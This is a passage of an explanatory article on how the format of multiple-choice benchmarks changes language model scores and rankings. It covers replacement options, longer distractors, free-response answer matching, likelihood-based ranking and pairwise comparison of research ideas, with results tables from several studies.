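Swapping an option instead of adding one keeps the chance of guessing correctly constant. Elhady and colleagues removed one option at random from each question and put "None of the above" at the end of the list. "None of the above" became the correct answer if the removed option had been correct; otherwise the answer stayed the same. They left a question unchanged if removing the best option would make the second-best defensible, which was the case for about 20% of MMLU. They trained a classifier to find these questions, and it caught 98.9% of them in a hand-checked sample.

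Eighteen open models lost about 12 points on average across the benchmarks, with five solved examples in the prompt. These are some of the results, with drops calculated from unrounded scores:

| Model | Original | With "None of the above" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.6 | 72.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.8 | 67.0 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 64.5 | 12.6 |
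| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.7 | 54.9 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.5 | 59.0 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 60.8 | 53.4 | 7.3 |

The two largest Qwen models kept the top two places, but Qwen2.5 7B fell from eighth to twelfth. Altering the questions also reversed three of the eight comparisons between a model and its instruction-tuned version. Tuning appears to lower Qwen2.5 7B's score by 1.2 points on the original questions and raise it by 4.1 on the altered ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, a gain of 0.3 becomes a loss of 2.5, and for Mistral 7B, a loss of 0.8 becomes a gain of 0.7.

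Reluctance to choose "None of the above" cannot explain the whole drop. On MMLU, that option was the right answer to about a quarter of the altered questions, or 20% of the full set, so a model that never chose it would lose at most 20 points. Qwen2.5 7B lost nearly 26, so it must have failed on some questions whose original answer was still there, either because it chose "None of the above" too readily or because removing one option changed the letters of those below it.

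On a smaller group of benchmarks, the average drop was 5.2 points when models reasoned before answering, barely less than the 5.6 points for direct answers. The two models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points when they reasoned, while the untuned Qwen2.5 7B lost 14.6. Three commercial models lost between 3.9 and 8.2 points. Reasoning models also lost less in a medical study that replaced the right answer itself, according to PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*.

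### Longer options, negation and misleading hints

A distractor can also become more tempting without changing what it claims. *Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write longer versions of the options in MMLU questions, then substituted the longer version for only the right option or only one wrong option. In a question about France's capital, "Paris" might become "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine".

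| Model | One wrong option longer | Original | Right option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.3 | 60.3 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.6 | 73.7 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.6 | 85.4 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 85.2 | 89.7 |

GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2.5 7B is 11.5 points on the original questions and nearly 28 when a wrong option is longer. The lead disappears when the right option is longer. The effect also depends on how many words the longer option has. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 65.5% to 70.0% when the longer right option had at most ten words, and to 84.0% when it had at least twenty.

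GPT-4o had the answer key while rewriting the questions, so it could have given away answers. Its instructions forbade hints, and a manual check of 100 rewritten questions found a problem in only one. Anyone who uses a language model to write extra distractors still needs to check their length, because otherwise the new test may partly measure a preference for long options.

*MCQFormatBench* (Takizawa, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2025) tested nine models on variations of 600 MMLU questions. Some variations needed no subject knowledge, such as asking which of four listed options is not "washing machines", "books" or "music". Llama 3 70B answered 96.4% of these correctly when the question named three options by their text, but only 64.4% when it named them by letter. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 79.3% and 21.5%.

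Another variation added a sentence such as "73% of people believe that B is correct" to an ordinary question. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 80.2% to 47.2%, while its instruction-tuned version's score fell only from 82.8% to 81.0%. The smaller Llama 3 8B scored 9 points higher than its tuned version on the ordinary questions but nearly 15 points lower with the added sentence. Takizawa and colleagues used a more flexible rule to extract answers from the tuned models, which may have affected the size of these gaps but is unlikely to have caused such a large reversal.

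### An inflated old score or a new difficulty

A model may score lower on the harder version because weak distractors had inflated its old score by letting it find the answer by elimination, or because the new format adds a difficulty of its own, such as handling a negation or keeping track of a hundred sentences. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the old test overstated the model's knowledge in the first case, and the new test understates it in the second.

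One way to check whether the options inflate a score is to ask the same questions without them. In *From Small to Large* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.1% on the four-option version of Medbullets and 67.3% when it had to write its own answers. Correcting the first score for guessing lowers it only to 85.5%, so the options helped the model more than blind guessing would. That makes an inflated score plausible on this benchmark. A stronger test would examine the individual questions that a model answers correctly with four options but not with five. If the model can't answer them without options either, it was probably relying on elimination, but if it can state the right answer and then picks the new distractor, the problem is how it handles the list.

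The hundred-option results fit both explanations. Lee and Son treat the drop as a sign that performance with few options overstates competence. They also padded the prompts and matched their lengths, and concluded that ranking the candidates was a bigger obstacle than the amount of text. But with a hundred options from the full pool, HyperCLOVAX-Think chose one of the first ten sentences roughly 63% of the time, although only about 10% of the errors were there. This suggests trouble with the format, because the model could pick out the same errors from lists of four.

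Rewording an option can also make a question harder, even when the distractors stay the same. When Guo and colleagues removed the right diagnosis from the clinical cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" just over half the time. When that option instead read "I don't know", with the same three distractors, the model chose it only 25% of the time. Rejecting the distractors took the same medical knowledge in both versions, but the two phrases don't mean quite the same thing. A model that is sure all three distractors are wrong might reasonably hesitate to say that it doesn't know.

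## Taking the options away

When the options are removed from a question, the model can't pick the right one by luck or learn anything else from the list. It has to produce an answer, as it does for most users. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a study of real chatbot conversations in which multiple-choice requests made up only 7.2% of the tasks.

### Five versions of the same question

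Raman and colleagues ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, varying whether a model saw the options and whether it saw them before or after reasoning. Their conditions would turn the item about Earth's core into these versions:

| Condition | What the model sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Options in view | The question and all four options | Reasons, then chooses |
| No options | The question | Reasons, then writes an answer |
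| Reasoning first | The question, and the options only after it has reasoned | Chooses |
| Replacement option | A list in which "No other option is correct" has replaced one option | Chooses |
| Options only | The four options without the question | Reasons, then chooses |

On a four-option benchmark, the new option replaced the right answer in a quarter of the questions and a random wrong answer in the rest, so blind guessing still scores 25%. The new option was not worded "None of the above" because the options were in random order and it could come first.

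In the reasoning-first condition, ordinary models had to reply with a single letter once the options appeared. Models that always reason before answering thought again at that point, so they could still work backwards from the list. Raman and colleagues therefore treat this condition as informative mainly for models that can be made to answer at once, including the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off for the second step.

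### What remains after the credit for guessing

Models with more than roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, must be an exception, because it scored 77.3% without options and could gain at most 22.7 points from seeing them.

To allow for luck, Raman and colleagues added the expected gain from blind guessing to each free-response score. With four options,

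credited score = 0.75 × free-response score + 0.25

A model that answers 50% of the questions correctly without options has a credited score of 62.5%. If it scores 90% with options, the remaining 27.5 points are unexplained, and the paper calls them exploitation. Nearly every model scored higher with options than its credited score.

The exploitation measure is smaller than the gap that ordinary chance correction gives. Correcting the 90% for guessing gives 86.7%, which is 36.7 points above the free-response score. The exploitation measure is three quarters of that gap, so two papers could report quite different gaps "beyond guessing" from the same results.

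Reasoning models generally had the largest remainders, so the format favours them in comparisons with other models. Among reasoning models, size did not predict the remainder, and the three largest remainders belonged to models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly due to a ceiling effect, since nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options in view and a multiple-choice test could barely tell them apart. Their differences showed up when they had to write the answer. A ceiling also limits what can be learned about o3, since its credited score is already 83%.

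The size of these gaps depends on which questions the researchers could grade. They graded answers with a program that compared numbers and formulas, not with a language model, and the headline comparison includes only questions whose reference answer the program could parse. Text filters had already removed questions whose stems refer to the options or break off in mid-sentence, which cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. A legal question whose options each give a ruling and a reason could pass these filters and still be impossible to grade this way. The gaps of 30 to 40 points therefore describe questions with short, checkable answers and may not apply to others.

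The program could also reject correct answers that were more precise than the reference. It rounded the reference answer to the number of decimal places in the model's answer, so it would reject 3.1416 where the reference was 3.14. With the options visible, the same model would pick 3.14. Some of the "exploitation" may therefore be correct answers that the program rejected, and the paper does not estimate how much.

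### How the options help

Some of the gap comes from models working out a slightly wrong answer and picking the option closest to it. This accounted for about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Among other models, the share ranged from 18% for Qwen2.5 14B to 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

Another explanation is that a list of options can alert a model to a mistake, a warning it doesn't get when a user asks an open question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that models write longer responses when they see options. Typically a model first solves the problem without using the options. If its result is not on the list, it tries again or checks the options one by one.

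Models can also infer the answer from the text of the options. When models saw only the options, the weakest reasoning model outscored the strongest non-reasoning model, and Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance. Making the distractors harder did not reliably prevent this. Even after correction for guessing, reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's ten options than other models did from MMLU's four.

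Raman and colleagues then estimated what a model gains from having the question and the options together, beyond what it gets from either alone:

extra gain = (options in view − options only) − (reasoning first − 1/k)

Suppose a model scores 85% when it sees the question and options together, 35% when it sees only the options, and 65% when it reasons about the question before seeing the options. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the extra gain is (85 − 35) − (65 − 25), or 10 points. All but one of the models tested this way had a positive extra gain, and the Qwen3 models had larger extra gains than any non-reasoning model.

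This calculation counted a reasoning-first question as correct if either the written answer or the chosen letter was right, because some models wrote the right answer and then picked the wrong option. The rate of this error ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. The paper concludes that multiple choice remains a good guide to free-response performance if models do all their reasoning before they see the options. However, a low reasoning-first score may mean only that the model is bad at matching its own answer to a letter.

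### When the right answer may be missing

The replacement option, "No other option is correct", makes elimination riskier because the best remaining option may still be wrong. Reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower with this option than with the ordinary options in view. Either the new option or the timing could have caused the drop, because the models saw the list after reasoning in the replacement version but from the start in the ordinary version.

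How a model uses the replacement option helps readers interpret its drop in score. The 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 chose the replacement 58% of the time when the right answer was missing and 6% when it was present, so it was not simply choosing the phrase regardless of the other options. QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, chose the replacement about equally often in both situations (36% and 37%), so its score with the replacement option is weak evidence of whether it had relied on elimination before.

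Without seeing the question, reasoning models picked the replacement 56% of the time, although it was right only a quarter of the time. In many of their written chains of thought, they treated the item as a trick question. The replacement also reduced their average lead over other models in the options-only condition from 12.6 points to 5.3. Some of that drop is probably due to this suspicion rather than to weaker clues in the remaining options.

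According to the summary of the 2026 conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model selects is also often misleading about its actual mistake. An evaluator who designs each distractor to catch a particular misunderstanding therefore can't assume that a model that chooses it has that misunderstanding.

### Marking a free answer against a reference

A program that compares numbers cannot mark most answers written in ordinary language. Chandak and colleagues tested answer matching as a replacement for multiple choice. In answer matching, a model receives the question, the response and the reference answer, so it can compare the two answers without solving the problem.

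That last point partly answers the complaint that using a language model as the grader is circular. A grader needs knowledge of geology to mark "an iron–nickel alloy" without a reference answer, but if it is given the reference answer "iron", it only has to decide whether the response is close enough.

Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can mark those answers reliably. They measured agreement with the program's marks using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

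| Way of marking the model | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Answer-text scoring | 0.07 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter grader with a reference answer did better than a 671-billion-parameter grader without one. In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the disagreement came from questions that the model got right with options and wrong without them. The true-or-false version shows that similar totals can be misleading. It gives credit only if the model accepts the right option and rejects all the others. It put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the low agreement means that the two methods often credited different questions.

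These figures compare every method with the correctness of free responses. The low agreement for multiple choice shows that picking the right answer from a list is weak evidence that the model would have produced it unaided. It does not show that multiple choice fails to measure the skill of choosing from a list, which Chandak and colleagues accept it measures reliably.

Two of the paper's authors marked responses from four leading models of the time to questions with answers in ordinary language. They marked about 800 responses on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the latter a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The comparison used only questions that both markers considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Recent models that checked responses against a reference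 answer agreed with a human marker about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other. Models that judged without a reference answer agreed less with the human markers, and multiple-choice scoring agreed least.

The human markers also compared each response with the reference answer, since few people could check such questions from their own knowledge. The result shows that models can do this comparison as well as people, but an error in the answer key would mislead both. The selection process also removed many questions from law, history and psychology, where the options often show what sort of answer is wanted. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get the matcher to accept a vague response or several answers at once.

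### Rankings with and without options

Without the options, accuracy on the selected GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points across models, and the best model scored about 60%. Chandak and colleagues' ranking of 17 models also changed. Several small commercial chat models, including GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up when they had to write their answers. Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropped on GPQA-Diamond, and Gemma 3 27B and the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 dropped on MMLU-Pro.

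Using a different model as the matcher hardly affected the free-response ranking, so one grader's preferences are unlikely to explain the changes in rank. Chance is a bigger concern on GPQA-Diamond, because with 126 questions a score of 60% has a standard error of more than 4 points, and models with similar scores can easily switch ranks. Chandak and colleagues found only some of the changes statistically significant.

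Model rankings can shift even more in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compares rankings of seven models with and without answer options on three datasets. It uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs that swap order is (1 − τ) / 2.

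| Dataset | Kendall's τ | Approximate share of pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (general knowledge) | 0.09 | 45% |
| HRBench-4K (high-resolution images) | 0.52 | 24% |
| V*Bench (high-resolution images) | 0.67 | 17% |

On A-OKVQA, knowing which of two models does better with options barely helps predict which does better without them. But the multiple-choice ranking on that dataset was itself unstable. Rosenthal and colleagues tried 48 ways of labelling and punctuating the same options, and LLaVA-OV went from second-last to first when the labels changed from "(a)" on separate lines to "A." with commas between options. Its accuracy changed by almost 50 points. One cause is that some tokenizers merge the bracket and the letter into a single token, so the bare letter that the model is supposed to output never appears in its input. A ranking this sensitive to formatting could not correlate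 closely with any other ranking. HRBench-4K had the most stable multiple-choice rankings of the datasets tested, so its 24% is better evidence of a difference between choosing and answering.

The free-response scores may be less reliable because a language model marked the answers, Rosenthal and colleagues did not systematically check its marks, and some of the tested models belonged to the same family as it. The researchers also showed each model its own free response before giving it the options. This did not consistently restore the multiple-choice ranking, and accuracy still depended on the punctuation.

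### Safety tests can move the other way

Removing the options does not always lower the score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 matched items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Two of the five tests that supplied the items, MMLU and a set of factual questions about AI, measure knowledge. The other three measure behaviour that developers want from a safe model. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the third tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. Higher scores are better on all five.

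| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |

The scores are percentages, and the changes are calculated from unrounded figures. The options raise the score on MMLU, as in the other studies of knowledge, but lower it on the three safety tests. A plausible reason is that a wrong option on a safety test can offer the model an answer it might not produce on its own. The sycophancy items, for example, list the answer that flatters the user, while in the open version the model would have to generate the flattery itself. TruthfulQA's distractors may have a similar effect, though Gringras did not test either explanation.

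The BBQ gap is harder to explain. About four fifths of it came from items whose passages contain the answer, where accuracy was 91.1% with options and 99.3% without. The other items don't give enough information to answer, so the right response is to say so. Models might be expected to do better on those without options, since hedging comes naturally in free text. When the passage does contain the answer, an error can be a prejudiced choice or an overcautious "cannot be determined". Multiple-choice scoring counts both as failures, so the lower safety rate with options is not clear evidence of more bias.

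The change was much the same for every model on MMLU, where each lost between 7 and 11 points. A comparison between models would survive that, although a fixed pass mark would not. Sycophancy was different:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 | +16.4 |
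| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points with answer options and trails it by 15 without them. Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2 also switch order. The test has only 70 questions. If they are treated as a random sample, each of the top two models' scores has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so neither 15-point lead is conclusive by itself. The 30-point swing from one lead to the other is harder to attribute to chance.

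### The judge as a second source of error

In Gringras's experiment, a program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice responses, while the model Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended ones, using separate instructions for each test. Every gap in the tables therefore reflects both a change of format and a change of grader. If the judge was too lenient on sycophancy, some of the 19.6-point gap would come from the grading.

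The factual questions about AI don't rule this out. The same judge produced almost no gap there, but with ten items the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from −16 to +15 points, and the judge had different instructions for those questions than for sycophancy. The direct checks are also limited. A language model reviewed 30 of the open-ended BBQ responses and found no undeserved passes. GPT-5.2 re-marked 200 responses from a larger experiment in the same paper and agreed with 90% of the original marks on those it could use, but none of them came from the open-ended format test.

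A judge that was equally lenient towards every model could raise the average score, but it would not make one model gain 30 points more than another. The judge could explain the differences on sycophancy only if it favoured the way certain models write. That is possible, and blind marking by people could test it. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was not marking its own answers, because no Gemini model took part in this comparison.

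Errors on MMLU could run in the opposite direction. Gringras examined 32 responses that counted as correct with options and incorrect without them. Some were requests for missing information, and one was empty. Three of the 50 questions still referred to the options after they were removed, so they made little sense. When the models received the question directly, excluding those three reduced the advantage of multiple choice from 8.8 points to 6.0.

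### Options that disappear partway through

The options can also disappear without the evaluator intending it. In the main experiment of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, models answered safety questions both directly and through several kinds of scaffold, software that organises a series of model calls. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, sends each part to a separate call and then asks for a final answer based on the results. Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points.

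Gringras recorded the contents of individual calls in a sample of 150 map-reduce runs. The input to the splitting step contained markers of answer options in 75 runs. At each worker-call position, at most five inputs contained them, so the worker calls were in effect answering open questions. The final call saw the original options again and had to fit the results to one of them.

In a separate run of 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, adding the options to every working call, with an instruction to consider them, recovered much of the loss. Opus 4.6 got 189 right when asked directly, 157 through map-reduce and 186 through map-reduce with the options restored. GPT-5.2 got 176, 146 and 158 under the same three conditions. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 158 to 143 and stayed at 143 with the options restored, so missing options do not explain its loss.

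The TruthfulQA results show how much this differs from an ordinary open-ended test. Removing the options throughout raised the score by 5.7 points in the format experiment, but the map-reduce scaffold lowered it by 19.3 points in the main experiment. The experiments used different sets of questions, and splitting a task can itself lower scores. But part of the loss may come from the last step, where a model has to convert free text back into a letter. Some models in the reasoning-first condition also made mistakes at that step after writing the correct answer.

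## Scoring by ranking candidate answers

An evaluator can avoid marking free responses by supplying candidate answers and recording how they rank, but "ranking" can refer to two different procedures.

In likelihood ranking, the evaluator orders the candidate answers by the probability the model assigns to their text. Answer-text scoring is one form. Another turns each option into a full statement, such as "Earth's core is mostly iron" or "Earth's core is mostly basalt", and compares the statements' probabilities without asking the model to choose between them.

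In prompted ranking, the evaluator asks the model either to put all the candidates in order (full ranking) or to pick the better of two (pairwise ranking). *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a pairwise procedure in which each item in a pair gets a random letter as its label, the model sees the pair in both orders, and the evaluator counts the wins and discards unreadable replies. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, so this procedure takes 90 prompts even without repeats. The model's choices can also be circular, with iron beating nickel, nickel beating magma and magma beating iron, so that no single order fits them all.

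### Recognising an answer and producing it

The right answer ranks first if the model gives it a higher probability than the other candidates, even if that probability is tiny. Suppose a model gives "an iron–nickel alloy" a probability of one in a million and each distractor one in ten million. The right answer ranks first, yet the model would almost never write those words unprompted. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a related result about reward models, which score responses during training. A reward model built from a language model's own probabilities can identify correct responses that the language model is unable to generate.

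Producing an answer can also require searching through many possibilities, while judging one does not. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, anyone who can check answers can in principle produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference lies in how much searching is needed.

There is a similar gap between verifying simple facts and stating them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could state them. The researchers also asked GPT 5.4 about real basketball scores from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

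These figures imply that GPT 5.4 would do well at choosing between a right score and a wrong one. If it guessed whenever it accepted both scores or neither, and its two judgments were independent, it would choose correctly about 84% of the time. A model that always chose correctly for half the scores and guessed on the rest would be right only 75% of the time.

### One ability, three scores

Suppose that a correct answer beats each distractor with probability 0.9, and that the result against one distractor has no bearing on the result against another. To come first among k candidates, the answer has to win k − 1 comparisons:

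probability of ranking first = 0.9^(k − 1)

| Candidates | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 73% | 64% |
| 10 | 39% | 32% |

The same ability gives three very different scores, and chance correction doesn't reconcile them because it adjusts only for blind guessing. Getting a full ranking right is harder still. If a model ordered each of the 45 pairs among ten candidates correctly with independent probability 0.9, it would get the whole order right less than 1% of the time.

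Real comparisons are seldom independent. With a pairwise score of 90%, the first-of-four score can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and the first-of-ten score anywhere from 10% to 90%. A model scores at the top of each range if it ranks every distractor above the right answer on a tenth of the questions, perhaps because it knows nothing about them, and none above it on the other questions. It scores at the bottom if it never ranks more than one distractor above the right answer on the same question.

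The order of two models can therefore reverse when the number of candidates changes. A model that ranks the correct answer above a wrong one in 85% of pairs, with all its errors on the same questions, still scores 85% with ten candidates. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, scores 39%.

### When wording decides the order

An awkwardly worded right answer is at a disadvantage against every distractor at once, which is one way that independence fails. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* that models prefer, for example, "speed of movement" to "the rate of the motion". To measure the effect, they trained models on the same material in different words. They trained some on a collection of English text and others on its Spanish translation, and tested each model in the language of its training text. They trained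 another model on English text that had been translated into Spanish and back.

Their method, ParaEval, uses a language model to write about five paraphrases of every option, then scores each option by whichever wording is most probable:

score of an option = highest log P(wording | question) among its wordings

| Models compared | Test | Original wording | ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish, 1 billion parameters | MMLU | 33.5 and 30.9 | 34.4 and 33.9 |
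| English and Spanish, 8 billion parameters | MMLU | 41.2 and 37.8 | 42.1 and 41.7 |
| English and back-translated English, 1 billion parameters | HellaSwag | 44.5 and 40.1 | 41.5 and 42.7 |

Most of the apparent differences between the models disappear. The back-translated model moves slightly ahead on HellaSwag, after trailing by more than 4 points.

Janeiro and colleagues also tried scoring only the right answer on the best of several wordings. This raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 points in their detailed results, though their introduction gives 5 to 8. Part of that gain is automatic, because the right answer gets several chances to win while each distractor gets one. Giving the distractors the same advantage lowered accuracy on the science questions by 12 to 13 points.

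The matched models are better evidence, provided they learned the same things. The smallest English and Spanish models scored 33.1% and 33.2% on ARC-Easy when they had to write their answers, which supports that assumption. The TriviaQA results are less clear. The smallest English model still led by 4.4 points after the researchers added alternative reference answers, though the gap fell below 2 points when language models graded the answers.

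### Likelihood and prompting as models grow

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, compared the two approaches on the same questions. They tested 95 open models, from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on ten multiple-choice datasets totalling almost 89,000 questions. In the prompted version, the tested model saw the question and options and replied with a letter. In the likelihood version, a language model first turned each option into a statement. The tested model then saw each statement alone, and the researchers picked the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is per token.

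Accuracy from statement ranking improved slowly with model size and levelled off well below the best prompted scores. Many small models did much worse when prompted to answer, but prompted accuracy rose steeply with size and overtook statement ranking. This happened at a much smaller size for instruction-tuned models than for base models, although the two kinds had nearly the same statement-ranking accuracy at any given size.

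A developer measuring the effect of instruction tuning would therefore see a large gain under prompting and very little under statement ranking. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that tuning mainly improves a model's ability to turn its existing preferences into an answer, and changes the preferences themselves less. Wording could also be lowering the statement scores. For most models, the average difference in perplexity between the top two statements was close to zero, so a small quirk of phrasing could determine which ranked first. In a sample the researchers checked, 99% of the statements kept the original meaning, but such statements can still differ in how natural they sound.

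Using probabilities does not alone explain the slow growth. In an earlier experiment with 51 models, the same team scored each option's text after showing the model the question and the full list of options. These scores rose with model size about as steeply as prompted answers did, with no significant difference in slope. The difference appeared when the models were shown neither the question nor the competing options.

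The kind of question matters too. Lee and colleagues, whose results for MMLU and HellaSwag pointed in opposite directions, found the same split across their other benchmarks. These are averages for 22 models without solved examples:

| Benchmark | Letter scoring | Answer-text scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 77.8 | 41.5 |
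| OpenBookQA (science facts and reasoning) | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| PIQA (completing a physical task) | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence) | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Answer-text scoring does better where the answer continues or completes a passage, while letter scoring does better on questions that require comparing options. Continuing a passage resembles the prediction task that models train on. Up to ten solved examples narrowed the differences without removing them. Bondielli and colleagues' datasets include ARC, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but none of the three benchmarks that favour answer text. Their crossover might therefore come later on continuation tasks, or not at all.

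Predicting which format suits an individual question is hard. When Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on their grammatical rules for choosing the format, average scores fell by 8 points on MMLU and 17 on OpenBookQA, compared with using the better format throughout. A classifier trained on the models' successes raised the averages on the three continuation benchmarks by 6 to 7 points. However, its input included the index of the answer along with the question and options. If this was the index of the correct answer, the classifier could learn to pick whichever format favours that position. This would help explain why Qwen3 0.6B jumped from about 53% to 81% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%.

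### Turning generation tasks into selection tasks

Developers often want to follow a model's progress on tasks such as writing code, but generating and checking full answers at every stage of training is slow. Hangya, Küch and Gold (*From Understanding to Generation*, 2025) converted four generation benchmarks into selection tasks. For the wrong options, they used answers from other questions, plausible answers written by a language model, or code with small bugs. They scored the text of each candidate, adjusted for length, and compared the results with ordinary generation. They did this for eight open base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters at several points in training.

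| Original task | Correlation during training | Correlation of model rankings | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 2 times faster |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 13 times faster |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 5.5 times faster |
| HumanEvalPack (code) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 131 times faster |

Hangya and colleagues report that the conversions made evaluation more than 35 times faster on average. Most of that speedup comes from code, where the time per checkpoint fell from nearly two hours to under a minute. On GSM8K, the candidates contain long worked solutions, so scoring them takes almost half as long as generating an answer.

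Two scores that both rise as a model trains will correlate even if they measure different abilities, so the strong correlations during training don't show that the scores measure the same ability. On GSM8K, the selection score rose early and then slowed, while the generation score jumped late. The ranking correlations are based on few models. The p-values published with the first three match a comparison of five models, not eight, and with five models a correlation of 0.90 means that one pair of neighbouring models swapped places between the two rankings.

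The wrong answers were essential. During training, the probability of the right answer alone had a correlation with generation of −0.58 on TriviaQA and −0.19 on code. It tracked generation well only on GSM8K, and only when the answer included the reasoning steps.

### Choosing the better research idea

Pairwise choice can also replace a task whose results take a lot of work to check. For example, finding out whether a research idea works normally means running the experiment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) instead took 11,488 pairs of ideas from published leaderboards and asked models which idea in each pair had scored better on a given benchmark. A model got credit only if it picked the better idea regardless of which was shown first. GPT-5 scored 61.1%. Qwen3 8B scored 20.1% when it answered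 directly, and 77.1% after fine-tuning on such pairs.

The both-orders rule makes these scores hard to compare with ordinary accuracy and leaves no single baseline for chance correction. Mule and colleagues use a chance level of 25%, the probability that two independent guesses are both right. A model that always picks the first idea scores 0%, although it would score about 50% if each pair appeared once in random order. A model that always picks the idea whose name comes first in the alphabet should score about 50% under either rule, also without using any knowledge of research.

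This can cause confusion, as in an earlier study with the same rule. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes leading models that scored around 50% as no better than random guessing, but the same scores would suggest real, if modest, skill against a 25% baseline. Readers need to know how often each model was consistent to tell guessing from skill.

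Wen and colleagues also compared their system, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that could search for papers, with human researchers. On 45 pairs, the system scored 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. The system was scored more strictly, because it had to be right in both orders, while each expert gave one answer per pair.

Pairwise scores also depend on which pairs the evaluator includes. Mule and colleagues' fine-tuned model chose correctly on 70.9% of the pairs whose results were closest and 84.6% of those whose results were furthest apart. On pairs from fields outside language processing, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, so its 16-point lead over GPT-5 did not carry over. A model that reliably picks the better of two ideas may still be unable to propose a good one.

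### Where ranking is good enough

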